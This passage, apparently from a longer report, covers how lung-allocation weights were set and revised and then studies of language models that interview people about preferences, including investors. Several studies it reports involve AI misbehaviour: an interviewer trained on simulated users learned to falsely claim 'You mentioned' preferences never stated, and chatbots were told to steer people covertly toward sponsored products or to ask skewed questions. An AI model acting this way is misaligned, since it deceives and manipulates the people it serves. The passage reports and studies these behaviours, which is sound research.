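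The simulations contained a serious error. Patients with blood type O, who make up about half of those waiting for lungs, can receive lungs only from type O donors, but the simulations let them receive lungs from donors of every type. Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025) explain in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* that the simulations had predicted a higher transplant rate for type O patients under the new score. In the first three months, the number of transplants these patients received instead fell by 10%, from 308 to 276, while it rose for all other blood types.

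The policy reserved 5 of the 100 points for blood type, but type O patients received only 0.455. This is another case in which a weight means little without its range, because patients' actual points covered less than a tenth of the scale. On September 27, 2023, the network raised type O patients to 5 points. Type B patients went from 0.24 points to 2.24, type A patients from 0.05 to 0.30, and type AB patients, who can receive lungs from any donor, stayed at 0.

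Lyden and colleagues compared the six and a half months before the correction with the same period after it. They found that, after adjusting for differences between patients, the transplant rate for type O rose by 29%, from 40% to 52% of the rate for type A before the correction. They also estimated what would have happened if the corrected points had applied from the start.

| Blood type | Change in transplants | Change in deaths while waiting |
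|---|---|---|
| O | +57.8 | −4.6 |
| A | −48.5 | +4.1 |
| B | −9.5 | +0.7 |
| AB | about 0 | about 0 |

The number of deaths, which includes patients removed from the list because they had become too ill, stayed at about 105. The correction therefore made access to lungs fairer but probably didn't save lives overall. It also reduced the advantage of taller patients over shorter ones, although the points for height stayed the same. In a score that adds up many attributes, changing the points for one affects how much the others matter.

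The mistake was in predicting what the score would do, not in eliciting priorities. Even if AHP had measured everyone's priorities perfectly, the simulation would still have wrongly predicted how the committee's score would treat type O patients. The network found the problem by counting transplants and fixed it with new simulations, without asking anyone to compare attributes again. But choosing a remedy did involve values, since the correction moved transplants and a few deaths from one group of patients to another. The community's high rating for biology gives that choice some support.

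The overall results were encouraging, with the lung transplant rate 16 percent higher in the year after the score took effect than in the period before (OPTN, *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent One Year After Continuous Distribution*).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Transplants per 100 patient-years of waiting | 281 | 327 |
| Deaths and removals for illness per 100 patient-years | 24 | 17 |
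| Median distance from donor to transplant hospital (nautical miles) | 192 | 385 |

Type O patients received 218 transplants per 100 patient-years before the correction and 263 after it, similar to their rate under the old rules. OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* reported no change in the share of patients alive six months after a transplant. These are comparisons over time, so some of the improvement may have other causes, such as a change in the number of donors. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of early national and multicentre studies, also found more transplants and fewer deaths among waiting patients.

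The doubling of the median distance is what one would expect after reducing the weight of distance so much.

### The federal pause and the emergency change

Procurement organisations sometimes skip patients and offer an organ to someone further down the list. In October 2025, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, reported that this practice, called out-of-sequence allocation, had increased for lungs since the new score took effect. About 15% of lungs were allocated out of sequence in 2024. HRSA told the network to pause related work on points systems until it had dealt with the problem, according to the agency's *A Year in Review* (2026). Lungs were the first organ to have such a score, so the pause also delayed the plans for other organs.

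HRSA attributed the fall in compliance to ranking patients from a wider area, which it said had made the lists too complicated. The median number of hospitals with patients among the first 25 on a list had risen from about 8 to 15. Each patient's hospital has time to consider an offer, so reaching the twentieth patient can take more than 11 hours. A procurement organisation that is short of time may go straight to a hospital that usually accepts. HRSA also pointed out that compliance had fallen in the Northeast and Midwest, where the new score changed allocation most, but not in the West, where it changed little.

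The network's board asked the lung committee to consider giving more weight to placement efficiency. According to the first simulations, described in OPTN's minutes of October 30, 2025, a higher weight on efficiency would shorten journeys but would probably also increase deaths among waiting patients and worsen access for those with blood type O. The committee opposed any change expected to increase deaths. It preferred to speed up efficiency measures the board had already approved and to investigate the few procurement organisations responsible for most of the skipping.

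Members also doubted HRSA's explanation. Most skipping happened near the top of the list, before an organisation had contacted many hospitals. Skipping had also declined in recent months, although the score had not changed.

According to OPTN's minutes of November 17, 2025, twelve members voted to keep the current weights and monitor the trend. The vice chair then asked which option they would choose if the board insisted on a change. Nine chose a weight of 15% with a new scale that reduces points more sharply between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles, and three abstained. In the simulations, this option shortened the median journey by about 100 miles and reduced the number of hospitals represented among the first 25 patients from 16 to 14. Deaths rose slightly, but by less than the simulation's margin of error. Short patients and children would receive slightly fewer transplants.

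Three days later the board adopted the 15% weight as an emergency measure, by 30 votes to 2. According to OPTN's summary of the November 20, 2025 board meeting, skipping was by then close to its level before the new score. Board members wanted an improvement that would last after the extra scrutiny ended. HRSA had also told the committee that legal costs were diverting money from patients.

The change took effect in May 2026. To offset the extra 5 points, the network multiplied every other weight by 85/90. The other attributes keep their proportions to one another, but each step on the efficiency scale now counts about 59% more relative to them. The invented example below shows how this can reverse a ranking, assuming that the efficiency ratings stay the same.

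| Patient | Efficiency rating | Other points in 2023 | Total in 2023 | Total in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby | 0.9 | 30 | 9 + 30 = 39 | 13.5 + 28.3 = 41.8 |
| Distant | 0.3 | 37 | 3 + 37 = 40 | 4.5 + 34.9 = 39.4 |

Type O patients, whose points the network had raised to 5 in 2023, now get 4.72.

### Objections and public comments

Patient groups objected to both the decision and how the board had made it. In February 2026, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and 17 other organisations asked why the board had overruled a unanimous committee and when the public could comment. They argued that the skipping had largely stopped on its own and that the new weights would harm the patients who are hardest to match. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation later joined the opposition. According to the Lung Transplant Foundation, the society said that a major change needs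 rigorous evidence that a problem exists and that the remedy works, and that the board had evidence of neither.

The public could comment until July 3, 2026. The directors of the lung transplant programme at Tampa General Hospital warned that older patients with scarred lungs would suffer most. The score already puts these patients at a disadvantage because of their shorter expected survival, and many of them depend on distant donors. Another commenter, Neeraj Sinha, pointed out that nobody had modelled how the original score, the 2023 correction and the new reduction would together affect type O patients. In a comment that OPTN published in June, a transplant recipient with very high antibody levels wrote that she feared how long she would have to wait under the new score.

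By then, nearly 350 people had sent comments through the foundation's website, which offered a template, and many of the published comments contain the same paragraphs. The comments show that the opposition was organised and sincere, but neither the commenters nor the 196 participants in 2020 were a representative sample of patients.

The evidence for the change was thin. The drop from 16 hospitals to 14 is small compared with the earlier rise from 8 to 15, and the network says the change won't eliminate skipping. The evidence of harm is also limited. The simulated increase in deaths was too small to distinguish from chance, so the simulations don't show that patients will die because of the new weights. But a member of the registry that ran them told the committee that deaths on the waiting list are too rare to reveal a problem quickly, and that the death count doesn't include patients who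 may become much sicker before their transplants.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether the change has reduced skipping. At a meeting on June 5, 2026, a board member asked for public figures for each type of organ, which HRSA was still developing (OPTN, 2026). The board has to review the comments and vote again. Under its resolution, the emergency change expires in May 2027, twelve months after taking effect, unless the board adopts or replaces it.

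### What authority the weights had

The community's weights were always advisory. The committee had to consider them alongside the law, its own judgment and the simulations, and its final weights differed from them. This is defensible, because a few hundred volunteers spending eight minutes each shouldn't decide who gets a lung. But because the weights were only advisory, they gave patients little protection when the board wanted to change them.

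The 2026 change departs from the community's order as well as its numbers. Participants in 2020 gave biology (blood type, antibodies and height) 18% and efficiency 10%. The 2023 score kept that order, with 15 points for biology and 10 for efficiency. Efficiency now has 15 points and biology has 14.2. The change could be defended on the grounds that the board also changed the distance scale, so the 10% and the 15% don't measure the same thing. But the community's weights also depend on the range of the scale. If nobody fixed that range in 2020, the results can't be used to justify 10% or to rule out 15%.

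The participants also hadn't heard about skipped patients or lists that take 11 hours to work through, both of which mattered in 2025. Some might have given efficiency more weight if they had known. Others might have said that the right response to broken rules is to enforce them. Asking people again to rate the importance of efficiency from 1 to 9 wouldn't distinguish these views.

A better question would describe the predicted results of two complete policies and ask which is preferable. One policy might have journeys 100 miles shorter and two fewer hospitals near the top of the list, while the other might provide slightly more transplants for children and short patients. Vayanos and colleagues proposed questioning housing officials in Los Angeles this way. Respondents wouldn't have to interpret an abstract weight, and the question would include the range. The answers would still depend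 on the simulations, and an error like the one about type O donors would mislead the public as easily as it misled the committee. But the board would at least know whether the people affected accept the trade-off it is making for them.

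## Investment portfolios: language models that ask the questions

In the lung exercise, people could only rate six attributes that a committee had already chosen. They could add comments, but these weren't used to calculate the weights. A language model can instead interview people by asking open questions and interpreting their answers.

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach as generative active task elicitation (GATE). A language model interviews a person and then predicts her decisions from the transcript. The 388 participants had five minutes to convey which articles they would read, when they thought stealing a loaf of bread was acceptable, or which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 interviewed some of them, while others wrote a description of their preferences or labelled examples. The interviews predicted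 later decisions better than the written descriptions in six of ten comparisons, and participants found them no more demanding. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu.

GATE keeps only the transcript, so it has no utility function and can't calculate how much a person might lose by following its advice. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) combines the conversation with a numerical model like those in the earlier cases, and tests this system on choosing an investment portfolio.

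### How GUIDE builds its model of an investor

GUIDE describes each portfolio by features such as volatility and fees, scaled from 0 to 1. A preference dimension combines several features f into one score:

φ(f) = (λ₁f₁ + … + λₙfₙ) / (|λ₁| + … + |λₙ|)

The sign of each loading λ shows whether a feature raises or lowers the score, and its size shows how strongly. The table applies the paper's loadings for "risk tolerance" to two invented portfolios.

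| | Risk level | Volatility | Shares | Bonds | Liquidity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading | −1 | −0.9 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | |
| Mostly shares | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.48 |
| Mostly bonds | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.07 |

A portfolio's utility is the weighted sum of its scores on all the dimensions. This is the additive model from the introduction, with dimensions in place of attributes. GUIDE keeps 200 possible sets of weights, called particles, and gives each a probability.

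The developer defines the first dimensions, and a language model can propose more during the conversation. GUIDE accepts a proposal only if it can calculate the new dimension from recorded features, the dimension covers something new, and its features don't conflict with one another. The system can therefore add a criterion that the developer didn't list, but only if the data include it. If an investor refuses to own arms manufacturers and no feature identifies them, her refusal can't affect the ranking.

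The starting probabilities draw on a survey of American investors. The developer specifies which survey answers indicate which dimension. Software then looks for groups whose average differs from the overall average by at least 10 points on a 100-point scale. For example, investors over 55 might score 12 points below average on how far ahead they plan, with 80% of them scoring below it. The software turns this into a rule with a confidence of 0.8, which the developer can accept, edit or reject. GUIDE applies the accepted rules only after an opening phase of conversation, so that group averages don't influence the first questions.

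### From an answer to the next question

Each answer changes the particles' probabilities. When an investor prefers one portfolio to another, GUIDE updates these probabilities using the logistic response model from the section on prenatal testing, with γ = 2. Her answer has a probability of 73% under a particle for which the chosen portfolio is better by 0.5, and 27% under one for which it is worse by 0.5. The ratio of the first particle's probability to the second's therefore increases by a factor of 2.7.

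Free text requires an extra step, in which a language model reads a remark such as "I love volatility" and gives every dimension a positive or negative score based on what the remark implies about it. GUIDE then uses these scores to change the particles' probabilities by a limited amount. The limit prevents any single sentence from ruling out a set of weights, whereas one wrong answer to the car-rental system did lasting damage.

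At first, GUIDE asks only which dimensions matter to the investor. It then chooses among three kinds of question: a choice between two portfolios, a choice between two dimensions, and a question about whether a limit such as "nothing above 40% risk" is absolute. If a limit is absolute, GUIDE removes every portfolio that violates it, so the limit works like a feasibility constraint that the investor sets.

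To pick a question q, the system starts from its expected information gain,

EIG(q) = H(ranking) − Σ P(r) × H(ranking after answer r),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the investor's ranking of all the portfolios. Suppose four rankings are equally likely: ABCD, ABDC, BACD and BADC. Their entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If she answers reliably, asking her to choose between A and B leaves two rankings and 1 bit, so the question gains 1 bit. Asking about C and D gains just as much, although neither can be her favourite. The value of information, which the prenatal system used, would be zero for that second question. GUIDE also adjusts the scores, for example to favour types of question that have recently reduced its uncertainty, but none of the adjustments targets the recommendation itself.

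The interview ends when the ranking has settled and the leading portfolio has survived a few comparisons chosen to overturn it.

### Five invented investors

All the investors in the experiments were simulated. Tiwari and colleagues wrote five personas: an aggressive young investor, a balanced one in mid-career, a conservative retiree, one who cares about sustainability and one who wants to invest around the world. Each had hidden weights on the portfolio features, and the language model Claude Sonnet 5 answered questions in character. GUIDE's language steps ran on Claude Opus 4.7. Every system chose from the same 75 portfolios, and the researchers repeated each interview 50 times.

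The table shows average regret, which here means the persona's actual loss compared with her best portfolio, not a guaranteed maximum. The experimenters could calculate this loss because they had set the weights. OPEN and PEBOL are earlier systems that also combine a language model with Bayesian updating. The next three rows are reduced versions of GUIDE that calibrate the weights only by asking the persona to choose between portfolios.

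| Regret after | 1 question | 3 questions | 5 questions | 8 questions | 10 questions | 15 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 0.678 | 0.541 | 0.560 | 0.519 | 0.457 | 0.455 |
| PEBOL | 0.651 | 0.499 | 0.461 | 0.400 | 0.392 | 0.348 |
| No priors, no new dimensions | 0.442 | 0.269 | 0.233 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| Priors only | 0.444 | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.126 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Priors and new dimensions | 0.279 | 0.082 | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.027 |
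| Full GUIDE | 0.278 | 0.071 | 0.038 | 0.056 | 0.071 | 0.081 |

After five questions, GUIDE's regret was more than 90% lower than that of either earlier system, OPEN or PEBOL. Part of the gap may come from the language models, since OPEN and PEBOL ran on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.7 conduct interviews on their own, without GUIDE. GUIDE reached its lowest regret sooner than either model for two of the five personas and was only competitive with them for the other three.

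Tiwari and colleagues credit the early lead to the survey priors and the search for new dimensions together. But the priors alone brought no improvement, as the third and fourth rows show. The large improvement came when the system could also search for new dimensions. No version searched for new dimensions without the priors, so the experiment can't show whether the survey contributed anything.

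More questions eventually made the full system's advice worse. Its regret doubled between the fifth and fifteenth questions, while regret stayed low for the version restricted to portfolio comparisons. The researchers suspect that a late question of a different type can disturb a model that already fits well. They expect the stopping rule, which they switched off for the comparison, to prevent this in practice.

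The personas also suited GUIDE. Their hidden utility was a weighted sum of portfolio features, which is the form GUIDE assumes, so none of them had preferences that a weighted sum can't express. They also never misunderstood a question about finance.

### What people do in the same interview

Real people misunderstand such questions. For *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues recruited 64 people interested in investing. Each read a short description of an investor and played that person in an interview with a language model. The model correctly recorded 70% of the investors' preferences on average, compared with 85% for a human expert. For an investor who took risks on undervalued companies, the figures were 53% and 89%. Some participants confused growth stocks with value stocks. The model sometimes recorded preferences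 that participants had not stated, especially when they were unsure or contradicted themselves.

Participants then discussed four stocks with the model and ranked them. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.48 with an expert's ranking for that investor when the model had recorded most of the preferences correctly, and −0.23 when it hadn't. With an adviser that had no information about the investor, the correlation was 0.11. Yet people rated the personalised and uninformed advisers about equally on six of seven questions. They were also more willing to use an extroverted adviser than a conscientious one, although users of the extroverted adviser ranked the stocks less well.

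The study used Llama 3.1 8B, which was small even by 2024 standards, and current models would probably record preferences more accurately. But designers still can't rely on users to notice the remaining mistakes, and participants who confuse two kinds of stock will do so whether a person or a model asks the questions.

Simulated users lack some human faults, but they can also hide the faults of the system questioning them. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one interviewer by trial and error on a cooperative simulated user. The interviewer learned to begin questions with "You mentioned" and then state a preference the user had never mentioned. The simulated user accepted these claims, so the training never penalised the habit. In the GATE study, GPT-4 imitated people's answers well on articles and email addresses, but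 not on the ethics of stealing bread, so a persona that works in one domain is not a safe substitute for people in another. No one has checked the portfolio personas in this way, and Tiwari and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

### Guessing before asking

A language model can also supply the prior. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) gives a model a description of the decision and a short profile of the person, and prompts it to estimate what she would pay for each attribute. In a Swiss travel survey, for example, the model estimates how many francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. If the estimate is 30 francs, a minute saved is worth half a franc, and the software converts this into a starting estimate of her weights. It then updates the weights based on her choices.

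The researchers tested the method on seven datasets. One records real trips in London, and the other six come from surveys in which people chose between hypothetical options, such as cars or credit cards. With no data on a person's choices, the method predicted them 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than a prior with no information. That is useful when a service has no earlier customers, but a small survey can produce better predictions. By a measure that also penalises misplaced confidence, the model's predictions were about as good as those based on a survey of between 6 and 40 people.

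Most of the benefit came from what the model had learned about the decision in general. The table compares its accuracy with and without the personal profile.

| | Without profile | With profile |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss travel | 55.8% | 62.5% |
| London trips | 46.8% | 61.9% |
| Cars, United States | 56.5% | 52.3% |
| Cars, China | 44.6% | 43.6% |
| Electric cars | 55.9% | 53.5% |
| Beer | 40.6% | 48.2% |
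| Credit cards | 65.9% | 62.7% |

The profile helped most with the London trips, where it included facts that limit what a person can do, such as whether the traveller had a driving licence and a car in the household. For credit cards, the profile contained only age, gender and income, and accuracy fell. With 100 people per dataset, the smaller drops could be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that a model can infer a person's tastes from her demographic group.

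These averages also don't show whose predictions are wrong. A stereotype could improve the average prediction while making it worse for everyone who doesn't fit. GUIDE's rule about older investors, for example, has a confidence of 0.8, so it points the wrong way for one in five of them. How much harm that does depends on how much weight the system gives the assumption. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked the model for a plausible range around each guess, they had to widen the ranges about sixteenfold before the software could learn quickly from a person's choices. They used a fixed, wider spread instead.

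Asking a few questions should correct a wrong guess, but it may not change the average result much. Bose and colleagues' main system, CAPE, learns from complete preference profiles which preferences tend to go together, then asks each new user five questions and infers the rest. The preferences are about how a chatbot should explain things, such as formally or with humour. On a scale where a generic answer scores 0 and an answer written with full knowledge of the user scores 100, CAPE averaged 80.8, against 68.5 for a language model trained by trial and error. Assuming everyone had the average user's preferences, with no questions, scored about 75.5. Choosing the five questions at random worked nearly as well as adapting them to the user's earlier answers. All the users were simulated, so real people's inconsistent answers might reduce the gain further.

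### When words become the wrong numbers

A rule turns the answer to a comparison query, such as the laptop buyer's, into an inequality that anyone can check, but no such rule turns a sentence into a set of weights.

Suppose an investor says that she doesn't want to think about her money every day. A system might read this as a wish for safety, when she meant that she wants investments that take little work to manage. The invented example below has two funds and two dimensions.

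| | Safety | Ease | Utility with weights 0.8 and 0.2 (as the system reads her) | Utility with weights 0.2 and 0.8 (as she meant it) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund X | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Fund Y | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

If the system treats its reading as certain, it recommends X with a maximum regret of zero, and she loses 0.40. The calculation is correct for the translated weights, but the guarantee doesn't cover errors in the translation. Asking her to choose between X and Y would expose the error. This is a good reason to find criteria through language and weigh them through comparisons, as GUIDE partly does.

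GUIDE's "risk tolerance" label can mislead. It has negative loadings on risk and volatility, so a high weight on it favours safe portfolios, yet Tiwari and colleagues say that investors more willing to take risks should score higher on it. Software that applied both statements literally would start by assuming that a risk-taking investor prefers safe portfolios. GUIDE's language model is supposed to account for the negative sign when it reads free text, but a developer who approved a survey rule by its English wording could easily miss the conflict.

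Mistakes are easier to find if the system shows the person what it inferred. CLIPR, which Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) describe in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, turns a short interview into a numbered list of rules. In one example, the system asked how a participant liked drinks with a meal, and the participant answered, "Cold, always." The system wrote a rule to serve all drinks cold, so it might also serve the participant's morning coffee cold. The participant avoided caffeine after 2 pm, but the system recorded this as after lunch. Anyone reading the list could correct both rules.

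In a study with 30 people, CLIPR chose the right action in 84.0% of familiar kitchen tasks, compared with 69.5% for GATE. In new kinds of task, CLIPR scored 87.3% and GATE 85.3%, a difference too small to show which is better. All but one participant agreed that CLIPR's rules represented their preferences accurately, although the system still chose wrongly in about one in six familiar tasks. This suggests that people's approval of a summary of their preferences is a weak check on its accuracy.

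In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested editing on a larger scale, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. A language model first found ten dimensions for each topic, such as privacy or emotional depth. Each participant then made 20 choices. A preference model restricted to these dimensions predicted choices better than one that used ten random directions in the data, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 points for films.

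In some groups, the software also translated each choice into three statements about the person. She could keep each statement, delete it, or move it along a five-step scale from wanting to skip something to loving it.

| Change in accuracy from people's edits | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or delete | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Five-step scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

Edits helped most after only a few choices, when the software had little other information. But people in every group preferred the edited summaries, including the group choosing films, where deleting statements didn't improve prediction. A summary can feel right because the person helped to write it. An investor should be able to edit her profile, but the system should also test the edited version on a few choices between actual portfolios.

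### Questions that lead

Open questions can influence people as well as inform the system, and the bets showed that even the form of a question can reverse a preference. To look for such an effect in the GATE study, Li and colleagues compared the final judgments of people whom GPT-4 had interviewed with those of people who had only written a description, and found no shift. This is reassuring about short, neutral interviews. But because the study compared groups, it could have missed individual changes in opposite directions that cancelled out, and it didn't test questions designed to lead people.

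A question like "You mentioned that you prefer low risk" is more worrying, because it presents a guess as something the investor has said. The simulated users accepted such statements, but Bose and colleagues didn't test them on people. A system can avoid the problem by quoting the investor only from the transcript.

Chatbots can also lead users by stating a favourite. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,536 chatbot responses to shopping questions. ChatGPT expressed a preference of its own in 79% of the responses that recommended products, compared with 7% for Google's Gemini. The apparent preference was not very stable, because the recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a request.

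### An adviser with something to sell

An adviser's owner may earn more from one answer than from another. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how far a chatbot can steer people toward sponsored products in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They let 2,012 people pick an e-book and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored.

| | Chose a sponsored book |
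|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

When the chatbot persuaded people without a warning, fewer than one in four noticed any bias. As a group, they kept their book instead of taking a dollar about as often as people who had used the search page, so by this measure the steering didn't clearly harm them. After the researchers explained the experiment, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 points. Steering could do more harm with retirement savings, because high fees can cost an investor far more than a poorly chosen book.

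Users can partly protect themselves from language models' bias towards sponsored products. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that adding a short instruction to the user's request removed this bias in twelve models, except for harmful sponsored products.

These experiments concern what a chatbot recommends, but a conflict of interest can also affect the customer's choice through the questions alone. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) shows this with two pairs of headphones. Pair B is more comfortable, pair A is much better on another feature, and their battery life is the same. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. Two customers both truthfully say comfort, so an honest recommender picks B for both. This is right for the customer who cares most about comfort, but the other cares most about the feature the assistant left out,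 and for her A is worth 0.76 and B only 0.53.

Under Li's utility formula, B's maximum regret after that answer is still 0.53, because the feature the question left out might be the only one that matters to the customer. If the assistant had asked about that feature and comfort, maximum regret would have fallen below 0.03 whichever the customer chose. Li tested a regret limit of 0.05 in 40 simulated cases. Neutral questions led to a recommendation within the limit in 34 cases, compared with 16 for skewed questions.

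The skewed questions raised the share of sponsored choices from 40% to 70%, but the assistant asked them only when explicitly told to leave out the rival's strength. Merely mentioning the platform's commercial interest changed no choices. The test used simulated customers and simple products, so it shows that this kind of steering is possible, but not whether real shops do it or how people would respond.

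A fund company could use the same method with a system like GUIDE. It could also edit the priors without changing the questions, because the review step that lets a developer remove a doubtful rule also lets the company add a profitable one. The developer would see the change, but the investor would see it only if the company showed her the rules.
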